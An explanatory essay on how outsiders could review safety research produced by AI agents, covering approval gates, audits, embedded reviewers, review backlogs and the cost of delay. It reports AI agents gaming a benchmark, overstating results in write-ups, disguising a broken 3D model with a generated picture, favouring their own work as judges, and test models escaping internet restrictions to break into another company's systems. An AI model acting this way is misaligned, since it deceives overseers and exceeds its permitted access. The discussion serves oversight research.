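# Prior approval, later audit or embedded review: how outsiders can check AI-generated safety research

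## What AI-generated safety research is and the three ways to review it

AI safety research is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend and finding out whether they do. Much of it happens inside the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. People used to do nearly all of this work, but a growing part is now done by AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by writing code and running programs. The term *AI-generated safety research* covers safety experiments, methods, evaluations and arguments produced mostly by AI agents.

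Companies may use these findings to change how they train their next model or to decide whether to release one. If the agents make a mistake that nobody notices, it ends up in the model or the decision. An outside reviewer could check the work before the company uses it (a pre-approval gate), after the company has started using it (a retrospective audit), or from inside the company while the work is under way (embedded review).

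### What the research produces

Some safety research changes the model. A training method might add new examples or a new scoring rule late in training, so that the model stops telling users things that the information available to it shows are false. Other research measures the model. Researchers write sets of test questions, build simulated workplaces where a model could misbehave, or train "probes" that look for signs of deceit in its internal activity. Monitoring tools watch a model in use and flag suspicious actions. Safety arguments draw on all of this work. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An *overall safety assessment* is a judgement, drawn from many results, of how likely a model is to be safe.

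That last term comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute. It means an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden objective. A safety case, a risk report and one person's judgement all count as such estimates. Reviewers need a smaller unit to count, the *result*, which is one finding, method or assessment that could change a training or deployment decision.

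Results in safety research are hard to check. Researchers can train a model on mathematics, score it and try again, but they cannot test its honesty by putting it somewhere dangerous and waiting to see whether it lies. They rely instead on stand-ins such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for an experiment is a crisp task, but deciding what the experiment implies about an undeployed model is fuzzy, and the decision to release the model usually depends on that judgement.

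### How much of it AI agents now do

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed numbers. Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, and worked with people on more than 90% of it. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured. Anthropic made the measurements itself, using a scale from Epoch AI, an independent research group.

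The 26% covers all research and development, most of which is not about safety. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the portion used for research that AI itself carried out. AI-run work therefore made up about twice as large a share of the computing for safety research as of the computing for AI research overall. One week is a short sample, and computing power is a crude measure of who did the intellectual work, but these figures give no reason to suppose that agents do less of the safety research than of the rest.

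OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at the company still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

In an April experiment described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 studied how to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. This problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, is a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. A score of 0 meant that the strong model ended up no better than its teacher, and 1 meant that it did as well as it could. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents proposed their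 own ideas, ran the experiments, analysed the data and shared findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

In the same study, Anthropic tried the agents' best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and found no statistically significant improvement. Some agents also gamed the task. One skipped the teacher and told the strong model to pick the most common answer to a maths problem, because that answer was usually correct. The researchers caught this and disqualified the entry. They had chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most safety problems lack.

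Bowkis and colleagues describe an early and a late stage of automation. In the early stage, agents improve scores, build test environments and watch other models for bad behaviour, while people choose the research directions and assemble the overall safety assessment. In the late stage, agents also invent the research programmes and assemble the assessments, and people act more like a funding body judging the results of its grants. The companies appear to be in the early stage. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, supports this. According to a summary by the website Globaia, METR found that AI speeds up Anthropic's work mainly by helping researchers, and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

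Even so, agents exercise more judgement at the early stage than it seems. An agent that tests a model for misconduct has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenario, and how to interpret and present what the model did. Agents are also getting better at such choices. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

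### One result, from experiment to release

Suppose the safety team at a large developer wants its next model to deceive users less. It gives a group of AI agents some honesty tests and a small model to practise on. One agent reads the literature, proposes a training method and writes it up. After its code passes an automated check, the agent trains the small model and sends it to a separate program for scoring. The agents in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) followed a similar process. In this invented case, deceptive answers fall from 20% to 5%, even on questions the agent never saw. No decision depends on the result yet, so an outsider who reviewed it now could ask for a different test, which would take a few hours of computing.

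Next the developer's own staff have to accept it. A researcher reads the write-up, reruns the experiment on a somewhat larger model and sees a similar fall. That is a sensible check, but a method can work well on small models and have no measurable effect in production, as the April study showed. The team adopts the method for the next model. An outsider's last chance to reject the method without losing the developer anything but time is after this acceptance and before training starts.

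Training then builds the method into the model, and other work starts to depend on it. Agents tune later training stages around it. The monitoring team now believes deception is rare, so it drops a check it considers redundant. An outsider who finds a flaw at this point can still keep the flaw from affecting the release decision, but removing it from the model may require retraining.

Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model. In its overall safety assessment, it concludes that deception is low and gives two reasons: the model does well on honesty tests, and it went through training that reduces deception. These reasons are less independent than they seem, because the agent developed the training method using similar honesty tests. If the method taught the model to recognise such tests rather than to be honest, both reasons fail. An outsider could examine this inference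 after the model is finished but before it is released. If the outsider finds a flaw only after release, the developer can correct it but can no longer prevent the release. By then the model may also be working on its own successor, as in the sequence Bowkis and colleagues describe, where each generation of agents helps supply the evidence about the next.

The deception method thus affects the release both by changing the model during training and by changing what people believe about the model through the assessment. Any approval has to name the use it covers, because a reviewer might reasonably let the developer train with a method that is probably useless and harmless, but still refuse to let anyone cite it as evidence of honesty.

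### Three forms of review

Three questions separate the forms of review: when the check happens, whether work waits for it, and what the reviewer can stop or undo.

| Form of review | When does the check happen? | Does work wait? | What can the reviewer stop or undo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval gate | Before the result informs training or deployment | Yes, until the reviewer approves | Can stop the result from being used |
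| Retrospective audit | After the result is in use, usually on a sample of results | No | Cannot stop the first use; can call for correction |
| Embedded review | Continuously, while the research goes on | Only if the agreement says so | Can object early; any power to stop work depends on the agreement |

A *pre-approval gate* is a rule that a result may not inform training or deployment until an outside reviewer has approved it. After the staff accepted the deception method, they could not use it in a training run until the reviewer approved it. The agents could keep experimenting in the meantime, since the rule restricts only the use of results. A flawed result can still affect training or deployment if the reviewer misses the flaw, or if the developer does not think the result important enough to submit.

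In a *retrospective audit*, outsiders check results that are already in use, usually a sample of them. An auditor might draw the deception method from several hundred results that the developer used in one quarter, rerun the tests and discover the problem months after training. Correction then depends on *rollback*, which means withdrawing a flawed result and undoing what people or agents built on it, for example by retraining the model. If the developer has no duty to roll anything back, the auditor can only apply pressure by publicizing the problem.

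*Embedded review* is continuing review by outsiders who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's. An embedded reviewer could read a draft of the deception method and ask why the training examples look so much like the honesty tests. The definition covers reviewers' access and timing but not their powers. One company might let embedded reviewers hold up a training run, while another might only let them write a report. A scheme can therefore combine embedded review with a gate or an audit, and judging a company's announcement of "embedded" reviewers requires finding out what powers they have.

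### Reviewing research and testing a model

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside evaluators have typically tested versions of a model through an API, an interface for sending requests to the model from another computer. They see how the model responds, but not the company's live systems and working practices.

In the invented example, such testing would expose a training method that had plainly failed, because the finished model would still deceive people. It would be much less likely to reveal that the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. It could not show that the agents tried forty methods and reported the luckiest, or whether the method will work on the next model. To check these things, a reviewer needs the code, the failed runs, the write-ups and the chance to question the people who accepted them.

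METR has done some work that comes closer to reviewing research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative. The company therefore relied primarily on a survey of 16 staff members, which nobody could have learned by testing the model.

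In a later review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked solely from the company's internal August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Reviewers who see only documents can find gaps in an argument, but they have to trust the experiments behind it. Both this review and the earlier one assessed the company's case as a whole, and neither singled out the research done by agents.

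### What outsiders approve today

No current arrangement that has been publicly described gives outsiders the power to approve AI-generated safety research before a developer uses it. In 2026 METR tested Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated an incident at OpenAI. Anthropic plans for its embedded evaluators to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

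Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to have much more access than they have had, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a route to the board for serious concerns. Under their proposal, the developer still decides which recommendations to adopt, and then publishes its response. The legal duties they cite don't require a research result to wait for an outsider's approval either. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have qualified outsiders evaluate models, and an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with the law.

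Anthropic requires prior approval for every action that agents take on its main internal platform. Soni reported that this screening involved more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000. The screening limits what an agent may do on the company's systems, but an agent can stay within those limits at every step and still reach a false conclusion about whether a model is honest.

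## Measuring whether reviewers can keep up

Anthropic's screening system could make more than a billion decisions in a month because software handled them and each concerned a single action. A person reviewing a research result needs hours or days. Whether outsiders can keep up depends on four numbers: how many results the developer produces each month, how many of them reviewers can examine properly, what share are flawed, and what share of the flawed ones reviewers recognise. Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out and how fast it goes, but not on any of these four, so whoever designs a scheme will have to estimate them.

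### Estimating the four numbers

The number of results depends on what counts as one. If agents run 300 experiments to arrive at a single training method, and only the method can affect a decision, that is one result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses a similar unit called a contribution, which is a piece of work that changes the organisation's products or beliefs and may contain hundreds of agent runs.

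A reviewer can count findings by listing the past month's training and release decisions, asking which findings staff relied on for each, and tracing those findings back to the agents' work. The count should also include results that staff have accepted but not yet used. The total is a minimum, because some findings change people's minds without anyone writing it down. A developer could also shrink the count by bundling several findings together. How fast the count grows matters a great deal, and nobody can measure that unless the counting rule stays the same from month to month.

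Reviewing capacity is the number of hours reviewers have divided by the hours a proper review takes. Bodkin and colleagues budget about 1,000 auditor hours for a pilot of 22 audits, or roughly 45 hours each. At that rate, 100 reviews a month would occupy about 28 people full time. Their audit method tests whether staff understand the work by having them explain it to outsiders. A review that also reran the experiments could easily take longer.

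Review time also depends on what the developer hands over. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate research in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% had public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A reviewer who has the code but no traces must either repeat the work or trust the write-up. Corrections also take up reviewers' capacity. If a quarter of results need a second review, 100 reviews cover only 80 results.

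To estimate the share of flawed results, a strong team has to take a random sample and examine it far more thoroughly than a normal review would. It should decide beforehand what counts as a flaw, such as an error serious enough that the result no longer supports the decision it informed. Suppose the team examines 60 results and finds 3 flawed. The estimate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. With 20 flawed results out of 400, the interval narrows to about 3% to 8%. Both estimates will be too low if the team misses flaws.

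Some evidence on raw output comes from Epoch AI, which tested models on its own staff's work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and their write-ups overstated what they had done.

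A developer's own staff will catch some of these errors before accepting a result, so the Epoch figures don't measure the share of accepted results that are flawed. But they suggest that staff would have to catch many of the errors for that share to be as low as 5%.

The catch rate is easiest to measure with planted errors. Someone inserts known flaws into 20 results, mixes them with ordinary ones, and counts how many of the 20 the reviewers catch. If they catch 12, the catch rate is 60%. The method's weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of flaws they can think of.

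A second method uses flaws that arose naturally. Two reviewers examine the same results separately. Say the first finds 12 flawed results, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. The estimated total is therefore 12 ÷ 0.6, or 20 flawed results. The reviewers found 16 of these between them, so an estimated 4 escaped both. This works only if the two reviewers miss flaws independently. If both tend to overlook the same kind of flaw, their lists overlap too much and the estimated catch rate is too high.

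### An invented developer

The calculations from here on use an invented developer with these figures:

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Results in the first month | 400 |
| Growth in results | 10% a month |
| Reviewing capacity | 100 results a month |
| Share of results that are flawed | 5% |
| Catch rate | 60% |

The last three values stay fixed while the number of results grows. None of these numbers come from a real company, and readers who have better ones can use those instead.

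### Why the queue grows

In the first month, 400 results arrive and reviewers examine 100, leaving a backlog of 300. Even if the number of arrivals stayed the same, the backlog would grow by another 300 every month. It would shrink only if reviewers could examine more results each month than arrived.

With 10% growth, 1,141 results arrive in the twelfth month. If every result stays in the queue until it is reviewed, the queue by then holds about 7,350, which would take the reviewers more than six years to clear. The reviewers could check a quarter of new results in the first month, but only 9% in the twelfth.

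At 10% growth a month, arrivals double in a little over seven months, so hiring enough reviewers to double their number offsets only about seven months of growth. Even a team that could examine 500 results a month at the start would be receiving more than that by the fourth month. To keep pace indefinitely, the team would have to increase its capacity by 10% a month too, which means more than tripling it every year.

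Waits become a problem before results arrive as fast as reviewers can check them, because both arrivals and review times vary. Several results may come in on the same day, or one review may take unusually long. Reviewers cannot save idle hours from a quiet week to clear the backlog. Those with spare time soon catch up, but those who are nearly always busy take a long time to recover from a bad week.

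The simplest standard model of a queue puts numbers on this. It assumes that one team reviews results one at a time, that results arrive at random, and that review times vary widely around their average. The average time from arrival to finished review, in months, is then 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals), with both counted per month. For a capacity of 100 and a 30-day month, that gives:

| Results arriving per month | Average time to a finished review |
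|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 days |
| 80 | 1.5 days |
| 90 | 3 days |
| 95 | 6 days |
| 99 | 30 days |

At 10% monthly growth, arrivals would rise from 90 to 99 results in one month, and if they stayed at that level, the average wait would eventually settle at ten times the old one. Real waits would differ because several people working in parallel would each take longer over a review, and because results probably bunch up before a large training run or a release, which lengthens queues. Waits would still rise steeply near full capacity, so a designer who wants prompt reviews should plan to use perhaps 80% of capacity.

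All of this assumes that reviewers examine each result just as carefully when the queue is long. Under pressure, they may read faster instead. The queue then stays short while the catch rate falls, which is harder to notice than a growing queue.

### What happened to code review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this in public software. In October 2026 they reported on 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations, of which 179 were AI developers and the rest were larger organisations with prominent AI projects. They studied pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes that other people can review before a project merges them. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents left detectable traces, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. Together, the projects merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests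 in each quarter.

To identify AI-written changes, the researchers searched for signatures that coding tools leave in commits, accounts belonging to agents, and branch names that suggest AI use. They found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the second quarter of 2026. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no trace. They also separated out 42 "fleet" accounts, each with at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter.

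The median amount of code submitted by regular contributors rose 183% between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The table shows how review changed outside the fleet accounts. The last two rows come from multiplying out the study's monthly totals.

| | January–March 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes that a person reviewed | 77% | 79% | 71% |
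| Human comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People reviewed about the same share of ordinary changes as in 2024. Over the later period, the review rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when projects are weighted by number of contributors instead of number of changes, so a few busy projects probably account for it. The review rate for fleet accounts fell from about half to 20%, but that drop disappears under the same weighting.

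The drop in comments is more robust. Comments per thousand lines fell by more than half, both for AI-written changes and for others, and they also fell in projects that were active throughout the study. This is partly because each change had become much longer, and comments per change fell by only about a quarter. People wrote about twice as many comments per month in June 2026 as in early 2024, but on nearly five times as much reviewed code.

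The figures show that a steady review rate can hide a large fall in the attention each line receives, which a reviewing scheme that counts only completed reviews would miss. They do not establish that reviewers missed more bugs, because Bodkin and colleagues did not measure how many flaws got through. A short comment may save a project more trouble than ten long ones. Automated tools may also now catch small mistakes that people used to point out, and some code may need less discussion.

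The study's implications for research inside the leading laboratories are less clear. Their staff work under different incentives from open-source contributors, and they may discuss results in meetings that leave no written comments. Code is also easier to review than safety research in one respect, since a program often fails visibly when it is wrong. The laboratories use agents more heavily than these projects appear to. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One remark is not a measurement, but it gives little reason to expect that reviewers' attention has declined less there.

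The same data provide a rough check on the invented growth rate. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the number of pull requests grew from 134,000 to 285,000, or about 13% a month. Part of that growth came from new projects, and the number of pull requests per active repository grew about 7% a month. Pull requests are not research results, but 10% a month is not an unreasonable assumption.

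### Whether AI reviewers can fill the gap

AI models could do the reviewing. They cost less than specialists, and their number can grow as fast as the research. If AI reviewers with a 60% catch rate examined the 300 leftover results in the first month, the hypothetical developer would have no queue. But a reviewer that approved everything would also clear the queue, so the case for using AI reviewers depends on their catch rate.

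Models are well suited to clearly defined review tasks, such as rerunning code, comparing the numbers in a write-up with the logs, and searching for unreported runs. In Epoch's pilot experiment, an AI reviewer could easily have noticed that 22% of the runs returned nothing. Deciding whether those failures reflected the models or the setup took more judgement, and GPT-6 Astra got it wrong.

The evidence on models' research judgement is discouraging. In Anthropic's TASTE test, models had to predict which of several AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 did slightly better than chance. The other frontier models tested all scored within two standard deviations of chance, so guessing could plausibly explain their results. Choosing between proposals is a different skill from finding an error in a finished experiment, and the test did not include the newest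 models.

Hong (2026) did test newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reporting in November that none of six met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. That is a bad trait for reviewing AI-generated research, because an AI reviewer will often have to recognise when work much like its own isn't good enough.

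*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the same self-preference in eight models that ranked answers to medical questions, including their own. Every model placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists even when judges are given explicit criteria. The bias was stronger when a judge recognised an answer as its own, especially on programming tasks, so removing the author's name may not be enough.

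Not all AI judges favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) identified three capable models with little bias, and four others, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, that favoured other models' output over their own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own model family. Anyone using AI reviewers would have to measure each one's bias on the kind of work it will review.

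Even an unbiased model may be a poor check on its own copies. Two copies of a model learned from the same data by the same methods, so they are likely to share false beliefs. In the earlier example, if the agent that developed the deception method assumed that a good score on honesty tests meant honesty, a copy reviewing the work would probably assume so too. If the agent also checked its own work before submitting it, the remaining flaws are the ones this model tends to miss.

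Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of flaws and their mistakes are unrelated. The second catches 60% of what the first misses, so together they catch 84%. If they always miss the same flaws, together they still catch only 60%, and adding ten more copies of either one would not raise that rate. If the second catches a fifth of what the first misses, together they catch 68%.

There is little direct evidence of how much AI reviewers' mistakes overlap when they judge safety research. Africa (2026) mentions in passing, in the opinion piece *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, that Google DeepMind ran into juries that were "too correlated" in its work on debate, in which models argue a question before a judge. Different models from the same family may also be too similar to judge each other impartially. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that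 handle images as well as text, and found signs of favouritism in 9 of 12 pairings between different models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family.

An agent may also learn what AI reviewers like. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that GPT-5.5, when asked for a 3D model of a bathroom, built a malformed one and supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator. A reviewer who looked only at the picture would have been impressed. The center built an AI judge that opens the files and inspects them as a client would, but concluded that human judges are still necessary.

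A sensible scheme would use AI reviewers for the clear-cut checks, preferably a model from a different developer, though separate developers may still train on much of the same data. It would measure how often the reviewers catch real flaws in agents' work that people later found, since planted flaws may be easier to catch. People would still judge what a result implies about an undeployed model, so their time would continue to limit how much research could be reviewed. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper on automating alignment research, argues more broadly that institutional capacity constrains such research more than the models' intelligence does.

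If AI checks halved the time a human reviewer spent on each result, the hypothetical developer's reviewers could handle 200 results a month instead of 100. That would cover half of the first month's output, but output would double in about seven months, and the reviewers would again cover only a quarter of it.

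## Deciding which uses of a result cannot be undone

Reviewers who can cover only a quarter of a developer's results have to choose which ones should wait for review. They could require prior approval only where a later correction would come too late. Economists worked out much of the reasoning behind this rule decades ago while studying land development and accidents.

### Waiting for information

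*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop land now or wait, without knowing how much the land would be worth undeveloped. The owner can still build after waiting, but cannot undo building. If information about the land's value will arrive in the meantime, waiting has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out, which economists call quasi-option value.

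The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. Suppose, with invented figures, that farming would earn $100 million in each of two periods. The intact forest is worth $20 million in the first period. In the second, it is worth either $300 million or $40 million, with equal odds, depending on whether its plants turn out to contain something valuable.

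Clearing the forest now brings in $200 million. Preserving it permanently is worth $190 million on average, so the ordinary comparison favours clearing. But an owner who waits one period can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't. That plan is worth $220 million ($20 million, plus half of $300 million, plus half of $100 million).

The advantage of waiting comes entirely from what the owner learns. If the first period brought no news, waiting would be worth only $190 million, and the owner should have cleared the forest at once. Similarly, if reviewers cannot recognise flaws, a pre-approval gate only delays the developer.

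Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defended the original argument against a critic and pointed out that it does not rule out irreversible acts. Irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, which the decision-maker weighs against the costs in the usual way. They also distinguished what can be learned without developing a site from what can be learned only by developing it. Biologists can study a forest's plants while the forest still stands, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the coast of California, although a few exploratory wells may be enough.

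Safety research involves learning both by waiting and by acting. A reviewer can read the code for a training method and rerun its tests before anyone uses the method on a large model, so the developer can learn something by waiting for the review. But trying the method at full scale may be the only way to learn whether it works there. In that case, requiring proof in advance would block the method forever. A limited training run is the equivalent of an exploratory well, with a rule that nobody may use the resulting model for anything else.

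### Rules beforehand and liability afterwards

The landowner in this story gains or loses by the decision, but an AI developer may cause harm that falls mostly on other people. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared two ways to get a party that may harm others to take care: rules it must follow beforehand, and liability that makes it pay afterwards. The choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm in full, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

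A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), quantifies the weakness of liability. Suppose a company could cause $1 billion of harm, owns $100 million, and has a 50% chance of facing a lawsuit if the harm occurs. It expects to pay $50 million after an accident, so it takes only as much care as it would if the harm were $50 million. A rule set in advance avoids this problem, but a regulator who cannot see how risky each company is has to set one standard for all, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Shavell found that using both together is generally best. Liability alone is enough if companies always face a lawsuit and can always pay, and it adds nothing to regulation if the incentives it creates are very weak.

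An AI developer knows its own research better than any outsider does, which is a reason to let it proceed and hold it responsible later. But a serious failure could cost more than the company owns, and investigators might never trace it to one training method among hundreds, which are both reasons for prior approval. A drawback of prior approval is that reviewers must spend time on every result they receive, including the sound ones.

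### The test as an inequality

These considerations fit into a short formula. A gate is worth its delay when:

**p × d × (1 − r) × L > c × t**

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the result is flawed | 0.05 |
| d | Catch rate: chance that the reviewer recognises the flaw | 0.6 |
| r | Share of the loss that rollback would recover | 0 or 0.9 |
| L | Loss from using the flawed result and never correcting it | To be found |
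| c | Cost of one day of delay | $100,000 |
| t | Days of delay | 10 |

The left side is the expected loss that the gate prevents, and the right side is the loss from waiting, which the developer bears whether or not the result is flawed.

Suppose 100 results go through prior approval, and each delay costs $1 million. Five of the results are flawed, and the reviewers catch three. The delays cost $100 million, so each catch has to save more than about $33 million. If rollback could recover nothing, prior approval is worthwhile for any use where a flaw would cost more than that. If rollback could recover 90% of the loss, catching the flaw early saves only the remaining 10%, so the loss has to exceed about $333 million.

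The term r is the share of a loss that a correction would recover, after subtracting the cost of the correction. If a developer spends $20 million on retraining to avoid a $50 million loss, r is at most 60%. Estimating r is more useful than asking the yes-or-no question of whether a decision is reversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observed that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and any loss is irreversible in some sense.

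It is easy to set r too high, because a developer can correct only the flaws that someone finds. If auditors check a quarter of all results, a flaw that never becomes apparent in use has at most a 25% chance of being found, so r for such flaws is at most 0.25 even with perfect rollback. A value of 0.9 makes sense only for flaws that become obvious in use or for results that someone is almost certain to check again.

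A gate that is worthwhile for a certain kind of result could also become wasteful when more results arrive, because reviews take longer. In the queue model described earlier, the average review takes 3 days when 90 results arrive each month and 30 days when 99 do. If each day of delay costs $100,000 and none of the loss can be recovered, the break-even loss rises from $10 million to $100 million.

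Outsiders should count everyone's losses, including those from delay. A developer applying the test itself would tend to count all of its own losses from delay but, as in Shavell's model, only the part of the harm it expected to pay for. A developer and a reviewer could therefore agree about every technical fact and still disagree about whether a result should wait.

L, the possible loss, is the hardest number to estimate. A developer can roughly estimate the cost of retraining a model, but there is no agreed figure for the damage from a model that deceives its overseers while helping to design its successor. If L is $1 trillion, a review with a 60% catch rate is worth $30 million even when the chance of a flaw is only 1 in 20,000. A reviewer who can choose any value for L can therefore justify almost any delay. The scheme should set L for each kind of use before anyone knows which results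 it will delay.

### Six uses, ranked by how hard they are to undo

The same result can pass the test for one use and fail it for another. For example, the invented training method from the first section, which seemed to make a model less deceptive, could inform six decisions, from running a small experiment to publishing a model. The table gives each decision an invented loss and recovery rate, and keeps the 5% chance of a flaw and the 60% catch rate. The size of the differences between the figures matters more than their exact values.

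| Use of the result | Loss if never corrected | Share recovered | Expected saving from a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot experiment | $50,000 | 90% | $150 |
| Change to a training recipe | $50 million | 80% | $300,000 |
| Internal use of the new model | $300 million | 60% | $3.6 million |
| Public release through an interface | $500 million | 50% | $7.5 million |
| Use of the model to build its successor | $5 billion | 20% | $120 million |
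| Release of the weights | $5 billion | 0% | $150 million |

In a pilot experiment, the agents try the method on a small model that nobody will use. If the method is flawed, they have wasted some computing and can run the experiment again. Reviewing the pilot first would cost more than the $150 it would save on average. Pilots also produce evidence reviewers will need later, so delaying pilots would make later reviews worse.

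A **change to a training recipe** puts the method into the next large model. The developer can still undo the change if it has kept a copy of the model from before that stage of training. Going back costs more as agents tune later stages around the method, so the 80% in the table applies only to the first days after the change and falls from then on. If review costs $100,000 a day, a $300,000 saving justifies a three-day review.

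**Internal use of the new model.** Staff use the finished model inside the company, partly because the method has convinced them that the model rarely deceives people. They can switch it off in minutes, but they can't necessarily undo what it has already done. Charnock and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which models that OpenAI was testing internally got around restrictions on internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

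It was also difficult to work out what had happened, which a developer must do before it can undo the damage. The outside investigators had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

**Public release through an interface.** Customers send requests to the model, but the developer keeps it on its own computers. The developer can withdraw the model or restore the old one the same day, but it cannot undo the bad advice that people have already followed or remove the faulty code they have installed. If each day of delay costs $5 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users, a $7.5 million saving justifies only a day and a half of review. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would justify a much longer review, because the loss would be far greater than $500 million.

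**Using the model to build its successor** can start before the public release, but it is harder to undo. The model may write training data for the next one, design its tests and interpret the results. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that automated development could compromise the systems used to build AI in ways that are "hard to notice and costly to revert". Their examples include agents that put dangerous goals into large volumes of training data. They are mainly worried about deliberate sabotage, but an honest mistake could spread in the same way.

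The model also supplies evidence about its successor. Bowkis and colleagues note that if the next model will do safety research too, its assessment must estimate both whether it is scheming and whether people will be able to judge its research well enough to assess the model after it. They add that when agents invent a flawed measure of safety, the flaw spreads to all later research that tries to improve the score. Rolling back one model would not undo these effects on later assessments and research.

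A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run, copy and change the model. The developer can later post a corrected version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one. Clymer and colleagues note that leaked systems can go on becoming more capable after the leak, and the same is true of systems released on purpose. They also acknowledge that wider access could strengthen defences against misuse and spread the benefits of AI. Those benefits belong on the right side of the inequality, as losses from delay, and they can outweigh the risk, but they don't make the release easier to undo.

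### Whether a developer can catch the problem and retrain

The ranking depends heavily on the recovery rates, and researchers disagree about how high those are. *Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay on Anthropic's research blog, makes an optimistic case. It compares safety checks to the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. It predicts that developers will not understand alignment well enough to get it right the first time, but that they can notice when they have got it wrong and try again.

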